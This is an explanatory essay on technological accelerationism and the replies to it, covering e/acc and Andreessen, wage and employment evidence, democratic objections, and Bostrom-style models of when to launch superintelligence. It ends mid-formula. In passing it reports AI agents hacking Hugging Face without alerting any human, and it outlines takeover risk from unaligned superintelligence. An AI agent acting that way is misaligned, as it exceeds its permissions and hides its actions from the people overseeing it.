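# Arguments for rapid, minimally constrained technological development, and the replies to them

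## What accelerationists want and where the view came from

Technological accelerationism is the view that people should develop powerful new technology as fast as they can, with few restrictions. In the 2020s the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and its advocates include investors, engineers, economists and government officials. Their basic argument is that new technology is the main thing that makes human lives longer, richer and safer, so whatever slows it down leaves people worse off than they could have been. Some also warn that a rival country could develop the technology first, or claim that nobody could stop its development anyway.

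An accelerationist, in this debate, is anyone who argues along these lines, whether or not they like the word. (White supremacists who hope to hasten the collapse of society use the same word for something unrelated.)

That statement combines two questions. The first is how fast a technology should develop, meaning how much money, talent and electricity should go into it and how soon its makers should release it. The second is how few restrictions those makers should have to accept. Journalists usually treat the answers as a single position. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war*, for example, describes accelerationists as people who want AI's capabilities to grow as quickly as possible, without safety worries or government meddling in the way.

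But technology can develop quickly under heavy restrictions. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years under military command, with secrecy rules that governed nearly everything its scientists did. A field with no rules may still barely progress if it has no funding. Restrictions also differ in how much they slow development. A requirement to guard an AI model's files against theft adds little time to a development schedule, while a licence that takes five years to obtain could end the project. So anyone who argues from "faster is better" to "remove the restrictions" must also assume that restrictions are a large part of what holds technology back, and that they prevent less harm than they cause.

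### From the Extropians to the White House

The debate over restrictions is older than the debate over AI and begins with the precautionary principle, the rule that a government may restrict a possibly harmful activity before anyone has proved the harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains the best-known version, which states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection.

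In 2004 Max More, a British-born philosopher, replied with what he called the proactionary principle. More was the leading figure among the Extropians, a group that formed in California around 1990 and hoped that technology would lengthen lives, raise intelligence and eventually carry people past the limits of biology. He complained that precaution means counting the harm a new technology might do and ignoring the harm of going without it. Under his rule, whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof and must count its costs, including lost benefits, as carefully as the risks. A restriction can still pass that test if it is in proportion to the danger, though some of More's successors dropped this allowance.

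The word "accelerationism" has a different origin. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, argued that markets and machines form a self-reinforcing process that does not need human purposes. In his account, it ends in superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A hostile CounterPunch essay, *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026), quotes his best-known line: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land did not mean it as a warning. In the 2010s, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to claim the idea for the left, with automation and a universal basic income as the goals. Their version did not last. A contributor to e-flux (2025) blames its uncritical love of technology, which was largely a reversal of the left's old technophobia.

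Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared in May 2022, when an anonymous account called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter. The New Atlantis recounts in *Tech Strikes Back* that several of the first replies asked what it was. The earliest known text is a newsletter post from the same month by four pseudonymous writers. The name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. By then, effective altruists had put much of their effort into addressing the dangers of AI.

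Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. They start with a claim about physics, that the universe favours matter that captures and uses more energy, and they treat capitalism as a form of intelligence that does this well. The part that matters for policy is their argument that regulators work from crude models of a system too complex for anyone to steer, and that central control suppresses the variety a civilisation needs to adapt. They conclude that it is best to let the free market find uses for new technologies. Jezos also professes no particular loyalty to human biology, and part of the movement calls itself post-humanist and expects intelligence to move into machines.

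By November 2023 the movement could fill a San Francisco nightclub. In *The Automation Race*, the journalist Kevin Roose describes a banner there that read "Accelerate or Die" and reports that the movement's followers wanted developers to publish AI software openly so that big corporations could not control it. A few weeks after the event, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

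The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a wide public with an essay published on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He is a techno-optimist, someone who holds that technology is the main source of human welfare and can solve most problems, including those it causes. Andreessen goes further and claims that it can solve every material problem. The essay is a long string of sentences that begin "We believe". It has no notes, but ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet whose 1909 Futurist manifesto Andreessen paraphrases.

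Andreessen also lists enemies, including existential risk, "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. He claims that precaution would have prevented nearly all progress since fire, and that the principle's inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power; historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy of the early 1970s. He calls the principle deeply immoral and thinks it still causes enormous needless suffering, so he wants to abandon it entirely, whereas More wanted restrictions to pass a test. In a separate passage on markets, Andreessen borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy depends on lies with the people closest to the buyer, and that no central planner can collect it. This is a serious argument against central economic planning, which is Andreessen's target, but it would be weaker against a particular safety rule, which may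 need only a little knowledge about a single danger.

Land, Andreessen and Verdon disagree about whether acceleration is for people, though the press often puts them in one camp. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but Land's machine leaves humans behind, while Andreessen writes that it "works for us". Verdon's view is between theirs, since he wants civilisation to grow but does not insist that it stay human.

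Andreessen was also one of the Silicon Valley figures who switched their support to the Republicans. According to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), he felt that a Democratic government was trying to dictate terms to the industry. After the 2024 election, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office and brought in the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a survey in the Spanish technology press, argues that accelerationism became official national policy under Trump.

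That seems right about speed but only half right about restrictions. The same survey reports that the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A judge has since blocked much of the measure on the grounds that it was retaliation. The government wants fast AI, but it is interfering in the industry when it punishes a developer for setting its own limits.

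WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who want regulation. According to Xataka, the fund raised more than 75 million dollars in a recent round, and Anthropic gave 20 million to the opposing side. The quarrel turned bitter in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI firms called for a slowdown. Trump's circle turned on effective altruism. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the White House accused the movement in a memo of caring more about saving shrimp than families, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism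 wants to tell its own story* (2026).

AI is far stronger than it was when Andreessen wrote. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the check and knew of at least three others who had done so, as Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Formal acceptance will take longer, because the institute that offers a prize for the proof requires a peer-reviewed publication and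 two years of scrutiny, as Gulf News notes in *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, have also done things that nobody asked for. WVIA describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. The economic effects are uneven. Shopping through AI agents grew eighty-fold in three months, according to thezvi's weekly commentary *AI #196*, but from a base too small to affect the wider economy. The e/acc label has largely faded online, but the movement's main demand has supporters in the White House and now faces opposition from the heads of some of the leading AI companies.

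### The advocates

Market techno-optimists such as Andreessen and Horowitz argue that invention and free markets have made people richer for three centuries, and that AI is the next such invention. Verdon and bayeslord base their case on nature, and would count more intelligence and more energy use as progress even if machines did most of the thinking.

Growth economists argue from compounding, as Tyler Cowen of George Mason University does in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one that grows by 1 per cent takes about 70, so over a few generations a small drop in the growth rate can outweigh a large one-off gain. Cowen does accept limits on the pursuit of growth, above all human rights. The related "abundance" movement wants governments to make building easier. *Abundance Between 2026 and 2028*, in Breakthrough Journal,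 lists Eli Dourado, Ezra Klein and Marian Tupy among the movement's writers, and Tupy is another of Andreessen's patron saints. But the movement only partly overlaps with accelerationism. Its victories so far concern housing and energy, and it wants a more capable state as well as fewer permits, so its members can hold almost any view of AI.

National-security advocates such as Sacks want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they oppose regulation because they think it would give China the lead. Someone who cares only about the lead could accept slower development as long as China slowed down more, but Verdon could not. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, also opposes a slowdown and wants light regulation.

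The critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, regards both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer over the tech industry's old impulses. Andreessen does have a financial interest, since his firm invests in technology companies. That is a good reason to check the arguments closely, but it doesn't settle whether they are sound.

### The critics

Critics who fear catastrophe can agree with everything Andreessen writes about vaccines and electric light and still want AI to slow down, because they deny that technology's past benefits show that faster is better. They are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their worry about AI centers on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If developers build a superintelligence before they know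 how to align it, these critics argue, nobody may be able to correct the mistake afterwards. In their view, the system could harm people without hating them, simply because they were in its way. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, holds a version of this view, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

Other critics object to concentrated power. CounterPunch describes the AI industry as an oligopoly that works closely with the state, and notes that seven technology firms make up 35 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models, gives priority to the harms AI already does over hypothetical ones. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres see the fight between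 accelerationists and Yudkowsky's camp as a dispute within a single movement, because both sides expect superintelligence soon and disagree mainly about the pace.

Distrust of AI companies crosses party lines. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared at the same conference to demand restrictions. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete break with China over AI.

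Critics object that rapid development concentrates power. Accelerationists reply that regulation does too, because fear of catastrophe is used to justify rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Both sides claim to be fighting concentration, and part of their disagreement is the empirical question of whether regulation would entrench a few large firms more than its absence already does.

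Another group wants to accelerate only some technologies. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would push ahead with those that favour defence and decentralisation, an approach he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Amodei is harder to place because he runs a company that builds some of the most capable AI models in the world but has asked the industry to slow down.

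## The argument that technological growth benefits everyone

The accelerationists' main economic argument is that technology makes everybody richer. Andreessen gives the fullest version of it, and without the "We believe" sentences it goes roughly like this:

1. Economic growth has only three sources: a larger population, more use of natural resources, and better technology.
2. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely.
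3. Free markets pass the gains on, because competition lowers prices and employers pay more to workers whom technology makes more productive.
4. So technological growth makes everyone better off.

Most economists would accept that long-run growth depends on technology. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated that extra machinery and buildings could explain only one-eighth of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. He attributed the rest to technical change. Andreessen's list leaves out machinery and buildings, but in Solow's model each extra machine adds less than the one before, so investment can't sustain growth by itself. The claim that markets spread the gains to everyone is the weaker part of the argument.

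### Nordhaus's 2 per cent

Andreessen supports that claim with a figure from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate. Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value and the other 98 per cent goes to society, and he concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

Nordhaus measured what he called Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits a firm earns by innovating. If a company finds a way to make a shirt for 8 dollars when it costs its rivals 10, it can at first charge just under 10 and keep most of the saving. As rivals copy the method, the price falls towards 8 and the saving goes to people who buy shirts. The innovator's long-run share depends on how much of the saving it captures at the start and how fast its rivals catch up.

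Nordhaus didn't trace individual inventions. He worked from aggregate figures for the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. In a 2004 version of the paper, he estimated that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the savings at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year. A simplified version of the calculation shows how the two numbers combine. If an innovation saves one dollar a year for ever, and r is the discount rate, the savings are worth 1/r today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and shrinks, so it is worth 0.07/(r + 0.20). Dividing the second by the first gives the innovator's share:

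0.07 × r / (r + 0.20)

A discount rate of about 9 per cent reproduces Nordhaus's result that innovators captured 2.2 per cent of the social returns. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) also estimated this share for major industries and again concluded that it was minuscule.

This is good evidence that inventors as a group don't keep most of what their inventions are worth, but it doesn't show how the other 98 per cent is divided. That share goes mostly to buyers, and people who buy more get more. If a company saves money by replacing its clerks with software, the calculation counts both the company and the clerks as part of "society". Productivity figures also don't subtract harms such as pollution.

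The estimate is also an average over half a century of ordinary competition, ending in 2001. If a firm could capture half of the savings at the start, and rivals eroded its share by only 5 per cent a year, the same formula would give it about 32 per cent. It isn't clear which case AI resembles. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, which suggests that users are getting most of the gains for now. But the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes how the largest technology firms moved quickly to hire talent and protect their existing advantages. Andreessen believes that markets prevent monopolies, so he doesn't expect those advantages to last.

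### Whether wages follow productivity

Lower prices don't help much if people lose their incomes. Andreessen answers that a market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, so technology, which raises productivity, must raise wages. He says 300 years of history prove this.

But technology can raise average productivity without raising marginal productivity, the amount that one more worker would add. Imagine a call centre where 100 people answer 10,000 calls a day. The owner installs software that handles 9,000 of the calls and keeps ten people for the rest. Output per worker rises from 100 calls a day to 1,000, but an eleventh worker would add no more than the hundredth used to, and perhaps nothing, so by Andreessen's own theory of wages, the owner has no reason to pay more.

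Andreessen also relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others, because their own time is limited, and he takes this to guarantee high employment at any level of technology. The principle gives a reason to expect that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't determine how much they will earn. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for 50 cents, and the supply of machines is unlimited, no employer will pay a clerk much more than 50 cents for that hour. To earn more, clerks would need other work that machines do badly or that customers prefer a human to do.

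Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, make the historical case against Andreessen in *Power and Progress* (2023). They call the belief that productivity automatically pulls wages up the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that productivity growth raises wages only if a technology makes additional workers more valuable, for example by creating new kinds of tasks, and if workers have enough power to get a share of the gains. One of their examples is the cotton gin, which made American planters rich and led to a great expansion of slavery. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an essay on AI and international law, contrasts their view with Andreessen's and quotes their explanation that workers and citizens in early industrial societies organised and "forced ways of sharing the gains from technical improvements more equitably".

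The best-known figures for this period come from the economic historian Robert Allen. In a 2009 article he named the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages about 2.5-fold.

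Andreessen is right about the long run, but the benefits took 60 years to start, which is longer than most people's working lives.

Historians dispute the size and cause of the pause. The wage figures depend heavily on assumptions about the prices workers paid. Gregory Clark built a different price index and found much faster wage growth. Allen compared the two indices in detail and ended up close to the pessimistic one. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied men hired by the year instead of by the day and found that incomes started to grow long before the Industrial Revolution, though partly because people were working more days.

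Nicholas Crafts raised a more basic objection in 2022. He agreed that wages lagged output when adjusted for the prices of the goods workers bought. But when adjusted for the prices of the goods workers produced, wages kept up with productivity fairly well, and labour's share of national income changed little. On that reading, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and employers didn't take a much larger share. Allen thinks employers did take a much larger share, but his explanation also differs from Acemoglu and Johnson's. He argues that the new industries needed a lot of capital, that profits paid for it, and that wages rose once enough capital had built up. An accelerationist could accept this and conclude that faster investment would have shortened the pause in wage growth. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, faster investment would have done little without unions and political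 reform.

On their view, AI developers should build machines that make workers more useful and stop trying to imitate workers. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites Acemoglu's warning that current development is liable to worsen job losses and wage declines, and argues that changing direction would require robust antitrust law and protections for workers and consumers. These measures constrain how firms use AI and needn't slow research.

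### AI and jobs so far

Several groups of economists have looked for these effects in employment data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or assist with, and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

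They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a base of 100), compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs.

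The researchers also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that the effect on workers depends on what people use the technology for.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when the researchers controlled for this, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell by half, from 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to say which estimate is better, because the control may remove part of AI's own effect, since formal education teaches much of the written knowledge that AI handles best. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their later 30-point relative decline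 only reversed that boom. The gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show. They found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who said they wanted a job but didn't qualify as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate but didn't change this result. They did find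 some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

Both results could be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a sales manager leaves the exposed occupations without becoming unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent. The lack of a significant effect in one summer's survey also doesn't mean that the effect is zero.

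Some economists think AI is not the main cause. David Deming of Harvard points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested for remote work, and the gap remained.

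Employers' expectations are clearer. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, with the work randomly described as either standardised or complex, meaning that it required judgement and knowledge of context. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work was complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all for juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would increase their hiring of experienced people to supervise the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too. These are intentions, and firms' plans often change.

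So far, the data don't support the fear that AI is destroying work in general, but they also cast doubt on the claim that everyone gains. If AI caused even half of the gap in the payroll data, fewer people at the start of their careers have jobs because of a technology that benefits others. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of AI optimists and pessimists, found that both largely accept that institutions affect who gains, but disagree about how easily policy can fix the harms and whether the harms correct themselves. An optimist can treat the missing junior jobs as a temporary effect of adjusting to AI, and a few years of data can't refute that.

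### Who decides

One objection to accelerationism is that it is undemocratic, because a few companies could impose a technology on everyone else. This objection could hold even if the technology made everyone richer, so it doesn't depend on wage figures.

In a Science editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), Chinasa Okolo proposes public interest AI as an alternative to accelerationism. It would be accountable to democratic institutions and serve public values as well as private interests. Okolo also wants progress, but wants it to be more equitable and sustainable. The British think tank IPPR takes a similar position in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), which accepts that AI will transform the economy but calls the current AI ecosystem "fundamentally misaligned with the public interest".

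Other critics focus on markets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises effective accelerationists for their blind faith in technology, but argues that their blind faith in markets is more worrying because they would leave a twenty-first-century technology to an eighteenth-century economic system. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), Vertesi, boyd and colleagues argue that the people who fund and build AI are trying to preserve their own networks of wealth and power, and that much public debate about AI distracts from this.

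Andreessen would reply that everyone gets to decide through markets. A sale needs a willing buyer and seller, and a company that makes things nobody wants will fail. By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, almost all of whom could have stopped at any time. Advocates also doubt that regulators would represent the public any better, since large firms can capture them. Andreessen concedes it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with material abundance more than makes up for it.

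The market reply is a good one for buyers, but a purchase shows only that the buyer and the seller consented. A job applicant whom an AI system screens out didn't buy the system, and neither did an illustrator whose pictures a developer used to train a model. People with more money also get more say in a market, which isn't how democracies are supposed to work. And compensating people with abundance for a choice they lost is different from getting their agreement to lose it.

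The critics' objection about consent also applies to electric light and the internet, which nobody voted on. If every new technology needed everyone's consent, there would be no new technology. A more reasonable standard is that elected governments should be able to set the terms, and by that standard accelerationism has some democratic backing. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump won. But elections decide many things at once. When Gallup asked Americans about AI specifically in 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. Many of them presumably use AI themselves, but people can use a technology and still want it regulated.

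*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that democratic control would help much. It calls this hope the "democracy fallacy", arguing that modern democracies have always coexisted with private economic power and do nothing to reverse the inequality it produces. That seems too strong. In Britain, trade unions became legal and many working men gained the vote in the same decades that workers' wages began to outpace output. Historians disagree about how much those reforms contributed to the rise in wages, but the reforms make it hard to claim that democratic pressure achieves nothing.

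## The argument from the costs of delay

Andreessen also argues that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, including deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He calls these deaths "a form of murder". This argument doesn't depend on how markets divide the gains.

If a technology would save a certain number of lives every year once it exists, then each year of delay means that many more people die. This is true of a vaccine, and it would be true of an AI that discovered vaccines. Someone who delays a technology fails to save these people, which isn't the same as killing them, so Andreessen is wrong to call it murder. By his standard, an investor who put money into a photo-sharing app instead of a cancer drug would be a murderer too. But the deaths still matter, and anyone who wants a delay should be able to justify it to the people who would die waiting.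 The usual justification is that the delay would make a catastrophe less likely, so the argument depends on how the deaths the delay would be expected to prevent compare with the deaths the technology would have prevented in that time.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that a new technology would prevent every one of those deaths but might also kill everybody, and that waiting a year would make the catastrophe less likely. If every life counts equally, the year costs 60 million lives. Cutting the risk by an amount x saves, on average, x times 8.2 billion lives. The two are equal when

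x = 60 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0073

So the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.2. If the technology would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, a cut of 0.07 points is enough. A ten-year wait for the complete cure would have to cut the risk by 7.3 points.

These figures depend on the assumptions. Most people who die in any year are old, so the estimated loss from delay is smaller when counted in years of life instead of lives. If the people who died would otherwise have lived another ten years on average, and the average person alive has about 40 years left, the threshold for a one-year delay falls from 0.7 points to about 0.2. But if the technology also stopped ageing, those who died during the delay would otherwise have had centuries left, like everyone else, and the threshold would return to 0.7.

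Slow adoption postpones the deaths caused by a delay in launching AI but does not reduce their number. Trials and factories may hold up an AI-designed drug for a decade, but launching a year later still pushes the whole schedule back by a year. The expected loss of life is smaller if ordinary medicine would have caught up before AI's cures reached everyone. It is also smaller if the technology is very dangerous, because people who die during the delay would have benefited only if the launch had gone well.

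The calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk, which many accelerationists deny. It also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet.

### If future people count

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the argument about delay much further than Andreessen does. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with the unused energy that stars radiate into empty space. Bostrom estimated that if people settled the galaxies around ours, about 10²³ people could live there at once. Each second of delay would then mean losing about a hundred trillion potential lives.

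Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any policy could change the date when settlement begins by a few decades at most. If the settlement would last a billion years, starting a year late loses a billionth of its value, while raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point loses a hundredth of its expected value. An extra percentage point of risk therefore does as much harm as about ten million years of delay.

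The conclusion became a foundation of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a main moral priority. It depends on the belief that creating more happy people is good in itself, not just for people who already exist. It also depends on waiting being safe, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity while people wait for a safer AI.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) includes the danger of extinction from other causes during a delay. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) If those other causes carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction a year, waiting is worthwhile only as long as each year cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This threshold doesn't depend on how many future people there could be, because either disaster would lose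 the same future. In this example, counting future people at all lowers the threshold for a one-year delay from 0.7 points to 0.1, but some gambles on AGI could still be justified. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent.

### If only people alive now count

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined the same choice from a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die at once in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

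His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

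(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The same sum would also approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people as long as the other 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, since it looks only at the average. Bostrom uses this model as a starting point, and the later ones add some of what it leaves out.

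The most important addition is time. Safety research may lower the risk while people wait, but some of them die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The launch date that gives people the most years of life is then

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

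or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. The condition behind it is close to the break-even rule above: waiting pays as long as another year cuts the risk by more than the share of people who die in that year, after a correction for the chance that the launch fails and for the deaths that happen even after a success.

The table shows the best waiting times for some of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A 10 per cent yearly fall means a risk of 20 per cent drops to 18 per cent after one year.

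| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If it makes no progress, more people die because of the delay and the technology gets no safer, and if it progresses very fast, a year or two is enough.

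Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than it is because the death rate it uses is too high. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate about 205 million people would die every year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive are far from old. If the same formula uses the real rate of 0.73 per cent, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to nearly 12 years. This overcorrects somewhat, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait is still several years rather than several months.

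Other assumptions can move the best launch date earlier or later. In the basic model, an immediate launch is best if the risk of killing everyone is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the best wait becomes 29 years, because distant centuries count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again. And if people care less about each extra year the more years they have, the best wait is 4.4 years, when the risk would still be 48 per cent.

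Bostrom then separates the time before AGI exists from the time afterwards, when its developers have a finished system and must decide whether to release it. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their research. In his main scenarios the risk almost halves in the first 16 months, and then progress slows. In most cases the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. If the planner can also speed up development before then, it is often best to do so. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI is ten years away and the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 16 months, and launch almost nine years ahead of schedule.

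Only the first half of that motto supports accelerationists. The second half requires a company or a government to hold back a finished system that could make it enormously rich, which is a severe constraint. The case for rushing also depends on the late burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst without measurements. He doesn't think his models settle policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

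The best date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more. For the poor, this assumes the cures would reach them soon after the launch, but new medicines often reach poor countries late.

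People's interests don't predict their opinions very well, partly because people disagree about the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has fewer years to lose than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Growth against extinction

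Bostrom counts years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones started with income instead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate g and brings a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The society should keep going until

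v(c) = g/δ

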